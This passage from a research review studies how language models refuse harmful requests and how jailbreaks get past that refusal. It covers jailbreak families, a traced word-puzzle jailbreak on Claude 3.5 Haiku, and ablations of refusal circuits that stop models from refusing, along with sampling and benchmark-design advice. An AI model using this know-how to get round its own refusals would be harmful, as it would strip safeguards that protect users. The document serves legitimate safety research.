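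The study also found variation within the role-play family. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each role-play text into three parts and tested all eight combinations. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when combined with others. Two role-play prompts may therefore overcome refusal for partly different reasons, and a result for one wording may not apply to another.

### Vectors that transfer and probes that don't

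Two earlier studies seem to disagree about how much jailbreaks have in common. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that a vector computed from one class of jailbreaks could also reduce the success of other classes. Kirch and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers (probes) on a model's internal state to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes transferred poorly to attack types absent from their training data.

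The two results are compatible because changing a signal is different from detecting it. A vector can work across families because they share a later step, while a probe fails because it relies on something specific to the families it was trained on. In the earlier two-number example, adding either type's direction raises the sum by the same amount, so either one causes refusal. But a probe that reads only type A's direction would get 3.2 on a type A prompt and 1.9 on a type B prompt, so with a threshold of 2.5 it would miss every type B prompt.

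Latent Guard is a later test of transfer, though it detects harmful requests rather than predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed. Zhao and colleagues built it from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, none from the three jailbreak families. It transferred well to strings found by search but less well to persuasion, and they say it can fail on prompts unlike those used to build it. On successful persuasion prompts, its accuracy was between 41.6% and 75%, compared with 0% to 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text.

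Chua and colleagues tested whether one change to a model could protect it against several families of jailbreaks. Their training method, HARC, makes harmful prompts activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both before and during the response. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after HARC and after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which only teaches the model to refuse the harmful prompts.

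| Model and training | Rewriting | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Code disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen, HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% |

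HARC greatly reduced the success of three jailbreak families but had only a small effect on code disguise. Chua and colleagues attribute this to code-disguised requests producing weak signals along both directions, which leaves the training little to strengthen. This explanation fits the internal measurements, but ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't use the directions, also failed on code disguise. Neither method's training data seem to have included such requests, so the model may not have learned to refuse them.

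The table is therefore stronger evidence that code disguise differs from the other families than that the two directions explain the difference. A more direct test would be to add the missing harmfulness signal to code-disguised requests and check whether the model refuses. If it does, code disguise stops the model from recognising harm but leaves the later steps working. If it doesn't, code disguise must also interfere with how the model acts on the harm it recognises.

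## What can circuits traced on a few prompts show about refusal?

The harmfulness and refusal directions are averages over many prompts, so they can't show how a model arrives at a particular refusal. Lindsey and colleagues traced a few refusals and one jailbreak, feature by feature, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Their interventions are good evidence that the mechanisms they describe are real, but it is much less clear how many other refusals work the same way.

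### Building an attribution graph

The neurons in an MLP block usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates Haiku's MLP blocks using 30 million features. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, sets out the method. For one prompt and one output token, the researchers:

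1. Run Haiku on the prompt and save its attention patterns.
2. Swap the MLP blocks for the transcoder's features, keep the saved attention patterns, and add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output token, and drop the nodes and edges with little influence.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand and label the groups.
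5. Suppress or boost a group in Haiku itself, and check whether the later groups and the response change as the graph predicts.

The first four steps describe the replacement model, so the graph is only a hypothesis about Haiku until the fifth step tests it. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before running these tests. They give most weight to changes in the response, because their procedure guarantees some of the agreement between features. The graph takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to a particular word.

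### Three refusals with two kinds of trigger

One prompt was a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refuses, although it will advertise either product alone. Its refusals very often start with "I", so the researchers traced the graph back from that word.

Features for the two chemicals activated features for the danger of mixing them. Those activated features for harmful requests, which activated features for refusing, which then activated features that promote the word "I". The refusal features also suppressed another group of features that promote warning the user. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed three groups of features in turn.

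| Features suppressed | Haiku's response |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing the chemicals | Complies, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | A safety announcement |
| Conversation between a user and an assistant | An immediate warning |

A direct request for bomb-making instructions produced a similar chain. Features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making one, which led to harmful-request and refusal features.

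Haiku declined a third prompt for a different reason. The prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, and Haiku replied that it had no record of him. The features that represent being unable to answer seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Boosting the "known answer" features made Haiku name a sport, apparently at random. In one test that contradicted the graph, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the same question about Michael Jordan.

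A similar division exists in open models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identified attention heads that contribute to both kinds of refusal in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, it also found heads whose removal weakened the refusal signal more on questions the model couldn't answer than on unsafe requests. It does not claim to have found a complete circuit.

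### One jailbreak, several failures

The jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues traced hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, began to comply, and refused after one sentence. The graphs suggest a different explanation for each stage:

- While Haiku solved the puzzle, separate groups of features promoted different letters. No feature for the whole word became active until Haiku had written it, so nothing activated the harmful-request features.
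- Once the word was in the response, features for the weapon were active, but those for making one mostly were not. The two most relevant refusal features reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak levels on the direct request.
- When Haiku restated the request, the features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their level on the direct request. By then Haiku was in the middle of a sentence, and the probability of refusing at that point was only about 5%.
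- At the end of the sentence, features for starting a new one combined with the harmful-request features, and Haiku refused.

A good test supported the account of the second stage. Right after Haiku wrote the word, the researchers activated a feature for making the weapon, and Haiku could then refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the weapon raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%. Haiku had represented the topic but had not connected it to the request for instructions.

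The last stage is less well explained. Suppressing the new-sentence features changed only the wording of the refusal when attention patterns were frozen, but Haiku kept complying when the patterns could change. The important step therefore seems to involve attention, which the graph doesn't trace.

Small changes to the prompt also affected whether Haiku refused. After the researchers replaced one word of the puzzle, Haiku was very likely to refuse in the third stage.

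### Which prompts get traced

Lindsey and colleagues call their examples a biased sample of successes, because most of the prompts they tried gave little insight. They also expect different jailbreaks to use different mechanisms. When they studied how Haiku plans rhymes, they found features for planned words in about half of the poems. For the rest, they could not tell whether Haiku hadn't planned the rhyme or the transcoder had missed the features.

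This selection of prompts is a particular problem for studying jailbreaks. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method struggles with prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, with obfuscated language, and with explaining why a model did not do something. Many jailbreaks are long or disguised, and researchers usually want to know why the model didn't refuse. The jailbreaks they can trace may therefore be unrepresentative.

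Later work has extended the method to longer text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) built a graph for a 14-turn conversation, again a single case, in which a model went from refusing to complying and then to producing degenerate output.

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a close variant of the original jailbreak and found a different mechanism. When they spelled out the weapon's name letter by letter, Haiku refused. The graph contained features for the weapon and for harmful requests, but none specifically for making the weapon. Tracing back from the harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes, so the graph did not explain the refusal.

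The trace suggested an experiment. If the word "make" had little influence, replacing it with "detect" should not change the outcome. Haiku still refused, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create a bomb. It also refused a question about how to detect a bomb when "bomb" was spelled out, but answered when the word was written normally. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spelling resembles jailbreaks from Haiku's training, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Even so, someone who had traced only the direct request would have wrongly predicted that Haiku would answer the spelled-out question about detection.

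### A circuit from a hundred jailbreak prompts

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, used more prompts but only one kind of jailbreak. They studied Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful requests followed by strings of text found by automated search. One of their two datasets covered hacking and theft, and the other a wider range of harms. They used 100 prompts to find a circuit and 50 to test it, all with the same system prompt.

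Mehrbod and colleagues' method learned which edges the model needs to produce the first token, or the first three tokens, of a compliant answer such as "Sure, here is". The circuits contained 5% of the model's edges, or about 80,000. The researchers then ablated the circuit while the model generated its first token, and used the intact model to generate the rest. As a control, they started the response with a random token instead.

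| First token chosen by | Refusals, hacking and theft | Refusals, wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28% | 30% |
| Model without the one-token circuit | 36% | 54% |
| Model without the three-token circuit | 48% | 80% |

Ablation reduced attack success by up to 80%, according to the abstract, but a random first token already led to refusals on 30% of the same prompts, so the circuit accounts for at most 50 percentage points of that reduction. The smallest gain, from 28% to 36%, is a difference of four prompts out of 50 and could be due to chance.

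These results don't establish that the circuit can detect jailbreaks. A detector also has to avoid flagging harmless prompts, and Mehrbod and colleagues did not test any. They report that the ablated model almost always gave the same output, so it might start a refusal whatever the request. Llama might also use the circuit to begin any answer with "Sure", not just answers to jailbreaks.

They reported no tests on other models, jailbreak families or system prompts. The hacking prompts they print are all rewordings of one request, so that dataset may be much less varied than its size suggests.

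*ASGuard* (2025) compared more models but again studied one jailbreak family, a simple grammatical rewording. It looked for heads in four chat models that were important when the rewording worked but not when the model refused anyway. Intervening on these heads reduced the attack's success rate by 4–13%, compared with about 1–2% for random heads. The heads contribute to the jailbreak, but most of its success doesn't depend on them alone.

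### Existence, frequency and exclusivity

A traced circuit can support three claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This mechanism exists | One trace, confirmed by interventions |
| It is common | The same tests on a random sample of refusals |
| It is the mechanism of refusal | The same result for every kind of refusal, and no other route to refusing |

One well-tested trace can support only the claim that a mechanism exists, but that is enough to refute the claim that another mechanism is the only one. For example, the Batkin prompt shows that Haiku can decline a request without recognising harm.

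For the claim that a mechanism is common, the size of the sample sets a limit. Suppose a share q of refusals use some other mechanism. If researchers draw n prompts independently and at random, the probability that none of them uses it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on q when every prompt in the sample shows the familiar mechanism:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random prompts, all showing the same mechanism | Upper bound on the share that use another | Chance of missing a mechanism used on 10% of prompts |
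|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% |

Even if traces on five prompts all show the same mechanism, almost half of refusals could still work differently. A 95% chance of seeing a mechanism at least once, if it is used on 10% of prompts, requires tracing 29 prompts.

These bounds assume a random sample, so they don't apply to hand-picked prompts. Discarding unreadable graphs also makes the sample non-random. Suppose researchers draw 120 random prompts, get 30 readable graphs, and find the same mechanism in all 30. The 9.5% bound then applies only to refusals with readable graphs, and the other 90 prompts could all use other mechanisms. Rewordings of one request aren't independent samples either, and if the model processes them all the same way, a hundred of them amount to one observation.

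Lindsey and colleagues went beyond single cases by tracing graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. They ranked features by average influence and found several dozen that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. This is better evidence of a common mechanism, but an average can hide exceptions. If a feature had equal influence on 180 prompts and none on the other 20, its average would be only 10% lower than if it had influenced all 200 equally. It would be more informative to count the graphs in which each feature appears. The features also fell loosely into several groups, which the researchers take as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no signal.

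### Testing refusal circuits on new requests

Other researchers have tested refusal circuits on prompts other than those used to find them. *SafeEvo* (2026) extracted circuits containing less than 1% of each model's parameters. Every circuit, when run alone, refused all the harmful requests in a dataset unlike the one used to find it. Ablating the circuits' components in the full models reduced refusal to below 1%.

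This is strong evidence that many refusals share essential parts. But a circuit that refused everything would also score 100%, so the figure means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that MLP blocks push towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, while some attention heads do so mainly on harmful ones. A circuit that kept the MLP blocks' push but lost the influence of those heads might therefore refuse regardless of content.

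*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) tested a model on 64 held-out harmful prompts. The model refused 60 of them normally and 13 after the researchers ablated the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, about 1% of the candidates. Ablating three random sets of matched edges barely changed its tendency to refuse. The study does not claim that all natural refusal depends on one direction.

The 13 remaining refusals may rely on another route, or the circuit may be missing some edges that every refusal uses. Tracing those 13 would help distinguish the two explanations, but tracing more of the other prompts would not.

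*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) averaged patching results over 40 pairs of malicious and benign prompts. Patching affected refusal most in the middle layers, just after the harmful word, and less at the end of the prompt, where many studies measure refusal. Some searches find no compact circuit. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) ablated each attention head of a small chat model in turn and found no single head that refusal depended on, although it did not test the MLP blocks.

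### The case for small samples

Studying a few prompts thoroughly can reveal more than a superficial study of thousands. A probe that works on 10,000 prompts may show only that a model represents harm. Suppressing Haiku's features for mixing bleach and ammonia changed its behavior, which is evidence that those features help cause that behavior.

Detailed traces also produce hypotheses that researchers can check with little extra work. Chen and Lindsey needed only a few extra prompts to confirm that the word "make" hardly mattered. Computing more graphs is fairly quick too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that each graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. At two minutes each, 200 graphs would take less than seven hours.

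Interpreting a graph takes a researcher much longer, sometimes over an hour. Birardi and Paulo's automated grouping could reduce this work. Once researchers have identified a group of features, they can suppress it on a thousand prompts without drawing another graph.

It also helps to decide in advance what would count against a hypothesis. Birardi and Paulo describe how Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this for rhyme planning. A feature had to predict the rhyming word before the model wrote it and affect whether the model wrote it. Researchers could set similar conditions for a refusal feature before testing it on new requests.

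Refusal may also vary less than other behaviours because developers train models to do it. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in networks trained only on pretraining data, the general text a model learns from before it becomes an assistant. They suggest that a model first learns about many separate kinds of harm, and that later training connects these to general harmful-request features. If so, we could learn a lot about the later steps from five prompts about different harms, but little about how the model recognises a sixth kind. Rewarding a model for refusing doesn't guarantee that it will always use the same mechanism to refuse, as Haiku's refusal of the spelled-out word suggests.

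### From GPT-2 small to a large chat model

We can't infer from the IOI results how often a large chat model changes its refusal mechanism. Even among small models, name order clearly splits the circuits in GPT-2 small but not in Pythia-160M. GPT-2 small also wasn't trained to refuse. And IOI answers are one word long, while a refusal can begin partway through a response.

The lessons about method carry over better. A faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms, and an ablation can remove inputs that matter. These problems come from how researchers find and test circuits, so using a larger model doesn't remove them. IOI prompts are far more uniform than harmful requests. If swapping two names can change the signals inside a model, researchers shouldn't assume that requests with different topics and wording share a mechanism.

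The evidence from Haiku is mixed on how much its mechanisms vary from prompt to prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated, so the balance between pathways could change. But Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, so larger models may reuse more of their mechanisms across prompts. Neither finding was specific to refusal, so we don't know which tendency is stronger there.

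## How should prompts be chosen for studies of safety behaviour?

Tracing more refusals would show how much the mechanism varies only if the prompts represent the refusals the claim covers. Most studies draw on a few public sets of harmful requests, which tend to be blunt and are often repetitive. Many studies also compare these requests with harmless prompts that differ from them in many ways besides harmfulness.

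### What population does the claim cover?

Before collecting prompts, researchers need to decide which refusals they want to explain. The claim "this circuit makes the model refuse" could cover every refusal the model gives, or only refusals of direct English requests at the start of a chat.

The population includes the conditions under which the model runs. When Zhao and colleagues removed the marker tokens that normally follow the user's message, Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, fell from 96% to 58.9%. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, found Llama 3 models robust to missing format tokens, while Llama 2 and Gemma complied 7 to 30 percentage points more often without them. The two studies used different prompts and judged refusal differently, which may explain the disagreement. Studies should therefore report the exact chat format and system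 prompt.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with harmful requests that the model answers. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) reports that, in a set of 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not refuse 37.3% of the harmful ones. Researchers can leave such prompts out of a study of how the model refuses if they report how many there were, but they need them for comparison when studying what determines whether it refuses.

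### Which features of a prompt should vary?

Xie and colleagues rewrote 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways and tested eight models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the range of changes in the share of requests that a model fulfilled.

| Change to the request | Change in share fulfilled, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question instead of instruction | −13 to +2 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 |
| Persuasion (five kinds) | 0 to +67 |
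| Chinese or French | −3 to +15 |
| Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi | −58 to +60 |
| Encoding or encryption (four kinds) | −68 to +16 |

When the refusal rate changes, the refusals left to study come from a different selection of requests, even if the mechanism is the same. The outcome "refused" can also cover several behaviours. Xie and colleagues counted nonsense as refusal, and most models produced nonsense when they couldn't decode an encrypted request. A study of mechanisms should put such responses in a separate category.

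Compliance also varies with the type of harm. Across 56 models, models fulfilled an average of only 9% to 11% of requests involving harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, while most gave legal advice that a developer might want them to withhold.

The answer format can matter more than the topic. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. In all three fields, two models selected a letter abruptly in the middle layers when the question was multiple choice, whereas refusal built up gradually when it was open-ended.

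Prompt length and the position of the harmful content need to vary separately. If every harmful word comes near the end of a short message, an attention head that attends to recent words will look like one that attends to harmful words. Conversation turn and system prompt are harder to cover, because each multiplies the number of combinations. Researchers can reasonably fix both and limit their claims to the turn and system prompt they tested.

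The prompt set also needs harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How to kill a Python process". Without them, researchers can't distinguish a component that responds to alarming words from one that responds to harm.

### The sets in common use

AdvBench (2023) contains 520 harmful requests, all phrased as instructions. It is still popular. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to estimate which parameters matter for safety and described it as standardised and diverse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) used it alongside three other sets of harmful requests.

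Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, tested how diverse AdvBench is. They counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench consisted of near-identical prompts. At 0.85, about 11% of its prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of maths problems. HarmBench, a 2024 set for testing attacks and refusals, had fewer duplicates than AdvBench, at 16% for the 0.85 threshold, but still more than the 3.5% in its GSM8K comparison sample.

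AdvBench has more than the 57 different requests that the 11% figure might suggest, because each group of duplicates also contributes at least one. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data vendor with a commercial interest in better datasets, but anyone can repeat their test on the public prompts.

They also found that phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught" recurred, and they argue that real attackers rarely write this way. Circuit researchers therefore risk describing a component as detecting harmful intent when it is responding to a stock phrase.

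Existing datasets also cover topics unevenly. When Xie and colleagues sorted ten earlier datasets into 44 categories, self-harm had only about a third as many prompts as fraud, sexual content or social stereotypes. Their own dataset, SORRY-Bench, has ten requests in each category. HEx-PHI has 30 in each of 11 categories, according to *Beware of Your Po!* (2025). *Behind the Mask* (2025) addresses directness rather than topic, using prompts that hide harmful aims inside apparently ordinary system design tasks.

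| Set | Contents | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 instructions | Blunt commands, with heavy repetition |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests for standardised testing | Overtly harmful requests, with less repetition |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | Mostly direct requests |
| HEx-PHI | 330 requests, balanced over 11 categories | Differences between broad types of harm |
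| SORRY-Bench | 440 requests, balanced over 44 categories, plus 8,800 rewordings | Differences between narrow types of harm, and effects of phrasing |
| WildJailbreak (adversarial harmful part) | Requests rewritten with two to seven known jailbreak tactics | Disguised requests |
| XSTest (safe part) | Harmless requests with alarming words | Mistaken refusals |
| *Behind the Mask* | Harmful aims inside technical tasks | Indirect technical requests |

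None of these sets is a random sample of what users ask. Equal numbers of prompts per category make the categories easy to compare, but an average over all the prompts describes the dataset rather than a chatbot's traffic.

### Why a hundred prompts can count as six

Prompts from one template tend to give similar results, so each additional one provides less new information than an independent prompt would. Suppose a study has n prompts, with m from each template, and the results for two prompts from the same template have a correlation of r. The effective sample size is

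n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. The average of n independent results, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If each result has correlation r with m − 1 others, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large, the same as for an average of n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent results.

With 100 prompts, 20 from each of five templates, and r = 0.8, the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) = 100 / 16.2, or about six prompts.

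| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective sample (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 24 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

With only five templates, increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 adds almost no information, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 5/0.8 = 6.25. If all 100 prompts showed the same mechanism, the upper bound on the share of refusals that work differently would be roughly 39%, compared with 3% for 100 independent prompts.

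r depends on the measurement. It could be high for which edges matter on a prompt and low for whether the model refuses. Researchers can estimate it from a pilot study as the share of total variance that lies between templates.

Near-duplicates in AdvBench and rewordings of a single request behave like prompts from one template. If rewordings of the same request in SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.5, its 8,800 reworded prompts would count as about 840 independent ones. Such groups are still useful for testing how much a circuit changes with the wording.

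### Controls that change only the harm

The corrupted prompt determines what a circuit captures. For refusal, it should be harmless but keep the topic, length and format of the harmful prompt. For example, "Explain how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door" could become "Explain how to fix the lock on a neighbour's door". A request for a poem about autumn would be a poor match, because it also changes the topic and the kind of output.

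In an invented example of the effect on a circuit, one component represents locks and another represents harm. Refusal depends slightly on the topic and more strongly on the harm. Each component's score is again the change in its output times the sensitivity of refusal to that output.

| Control prompt | Score of the lock component | Score of the harm component |
|---|---|---|
| Poem about autumn | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
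| Fixing a lock | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

When the poem is the control, the lock component ranks first only because its output changes so much. A circuit built from many such pairs would mostly track topics.

Probes of models' internal states provide evidence that this happens in practice. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate AdvBench prompts from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. They replaced the harmful content of the AdvBench prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the AdvBench style.

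| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | On harmless versions | On paraphrased harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes labelled about three quarters of the harmless versions as malicious, apparently because of their sentence structure. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. A classifier that only counted words and phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original sets.

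A probe can rely on a cue that doesn't affect whether the model refuses, so these results don't prove that refusal depends on sentence structure. But a difference of means between AdvBench and Alpaca would include the same cues. Habibi and colleagues recognise that the features they selected might track imperative phrasing. They checked for this by using several subsets of their data and inspecting the features by hand. The subsets come from the same sources, however, so a difference in style between those sources could appear in every subset.

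One-word swaps can confound harm with alarming wording, since "pick" may itself be an alarming word. Adding harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests without them separates the two. Including both refused and answered requests in the harmful and harmless sets, as Zhao and colleagues did, also helps to separate harm from the decision to refuse.

Good pairs take effort to write, particularly because the two prompts must usually have the same number of tokens. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) call constructing pairs the practical bottleneck for new datasets. Their software library for circuit research, *CircuitKIT*, includes two methods that need no corrupted prompt, which could help when there is no close harmless match.

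*C-ΔΘ* (2026) avoids differences between prompts by using the same harmful prompt twice, followed once by the beginning of a refusal and once by the beginning of a compliant answer. But because the response has already begun in both runs, the circuit found may be the one for continuing a refusal rather than the one for deciding to refuse.

### Measuring refusal rather than "I cannot"

Many studies score refusal by the first token of the response, since generating and judging full responses for every intervention is slow. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) used the log-odds of a small set of tokens for each model family. For Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3, the set contained only "I", as in "I cannot".

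They also used this score to filter their validation and test prompts, dropping harmful prompts if it predicted compliance and harmless prompts if it predicted refusal. This filter could therefore remove harmful prompts that the model refuses with a different opening, along with requests it handles wrongly.

How well such a score works depends on the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* checked its tokens against full responses and had to add "As" for Qwen3-8B, which often begins refusals with "As a language model". For both models, the chosen tokens opened most refusals and almost no compliant answers. Habibi and colleagues used the probability of "I can't" as their score. About 88% of refusals in their data began with this phrase, but a refused prompt scored higher than an answered one only 76% of the time.

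The word that makes a refusal explicit can also come later in the response. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 87 of 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I", and a word such as "cannot" followed as the seventh token. A circuit for the first token would explain why the model starts with "I", which could also begin "I can help with that".

A contrast with "Sure" adds another problem, because the circuit then includes whatever makes the model prefer that way of agreeing. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Llama's most common non-refusals began with "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%). *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) used the same eight refusal words and eight compliance words for every model. The compliance words included "To" but not "The". It also compared the results with 16 random word lists of the same size. This comparison tests whether a component favours refusal words over other words,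 but not whether those words match how each model refuses.

Researchers can use a first-token score to rank components if they check it on each model and then confirm the important results on full responses. Xie and colleagues judged a response by whether it helped with the request, regardless of its opening words. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human judges and 100 is perfect agreement, keyword matching scored 37, and a small language model that they trained as a judge scored 81.

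### A worked design

Suppose researchers want to test the claim that an eight-billion-parameter chat model refuses harmful requests through one set of edges, whatever the type of harm. They limit the claim to single English messages in the standard chat format, with no system prompt. They choose ten harm categories and four styles: a blunt instruction, a question, an indirect request, and a long message with the harmful part near the beginning or end. This gives 40 strata, one for each combination of category and style.

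1. Write 16 requests for each stratum, 640 in total, with no more than two from the same template. Write a matched harmless control for each, and add 100 harmless requests that look harmful.
2. Set aside two whole categories (128 requests) and a quarter of the templates in the other eight (another 128). The remaining 384 are for finding circuits.
3. Generate several full responses to every prompt and judge them by content.
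4. Score every edge on each of the 384 requests with EAP-IG, using the matched control as the corrupted prompt.
5. Cluster the refused requests by their scores, with the usual checks for noise.
6. Trace 40 refusals in detail, ten drawn at random from each style. Also trace two typical and two outlying prompts from each cluster.
7. Write down what each ablation should do, then test it on the 256 requests set aside and on the harmless ones that look harmful.

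With two prompts per template and r = 0.8, the 384 requests count as about 213 independent ones.

Step 4 needs a check before the rest goes ahead. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of refusal circuits, warns that an attribution score can have the wrong sign and recommends activation patching to establish the real effect. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, attribution methods that take little compute did not produce reasonably faithful circuits. Comparing attribution scores with activation patching results on about 20 prompts would reveal either problem early.

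Of the prompts in step 6, the typical ones show what the members of each cluster have in common, the outlying ones are the best place to look for exceptions, and only the randomly drawn ones can show how common a mechanism is.

If the claim is true, ablating the shared edges in step 7 will stop refusals on both unseen templates and unseen categories, while ablating the same number of random edges will not. If ablating the shared edges works on unseen templates but not on the two unseen categories, the claim holds only for the eight categories sampled. If each cluster has edges whose removal stops refusals in that cluster but not in the others, the model uses more than one mechanism and the claim is false.

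### Reporting results, including failures

The report should give results for each stratum, or for each style if the strata are too small. Here are invented results for the 40 random traces.

| Style | Traced | Expected mechanism | Another mechanism | Trace failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt instruction | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Question | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Indirect request | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Long message | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
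| Total | 40 | 22 | 4 | 14 |

Between 55% (22 of 40) and 90% (36 of 40) of the refusals in this sample used the expected mechanism, depending on how many of the 14 with failed traces did. For long messages, the range is 30% to 90%. Sampling error widens both ranges further. Discarding the failed traces would instead give a single figure of 85% (22 of 26).

The total also depends on how common each style is in the population. If 70% of real refusals followed blunt instructions and each other style made up 10%, the range would be 70% to 96%. Researchers who don't know the proportions should report the results for each style separately.

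Readers also need to know how many prompts the researchers wrote, excluded and traced, why they excluded any, and which prompts share a template or source. Publishing the matched controls lets others check whether they differ from the harmful prompts only in harmfulness.

### What it costs and what a small team can drop

The main resource this design needs is people's time. Writing 1,380 prompts takes 115 hours at five minutes each. If there are four clusters, the design also requires 56 detailed traces, which take another 56 hours to interpret at an hour each.

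Computing takes little time and storage by comparison. EAP-IG with five steps needs about 12 passes through the model per pair, or roughly 4,600 for 384 pairs, which takes under an hour and a half at one second per pass. Storing the scores for about a million edges per request takes around 1.5 gigabytes in total. Xie and colleagues' trained judge assessed 440 responses in about ten seconds.

A small team should first cut the number of prompts per template, since a second prompt from the same template adds little. It can then reduce the number of categories and styles and narrow its claim to match. Five categories in two styles, with eight independent requests for each combination, come to only 80 requests and 80 controls. The team can also skip clustering and test whether the circuit from each category works on the others.

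Restricting the analysis to a few layers is riskier. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* applied attribution only to the five layers with the largest patching effects, partly because early layers represent harm rather than carry out the refusal. That is reasonable for locating refusal, but a study of variation that did the same would miss the early layers, where different types of harm are most likely to be processed differently.

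The matched controls, the unseen category and the count of failed traces should stay even in the smallest study.
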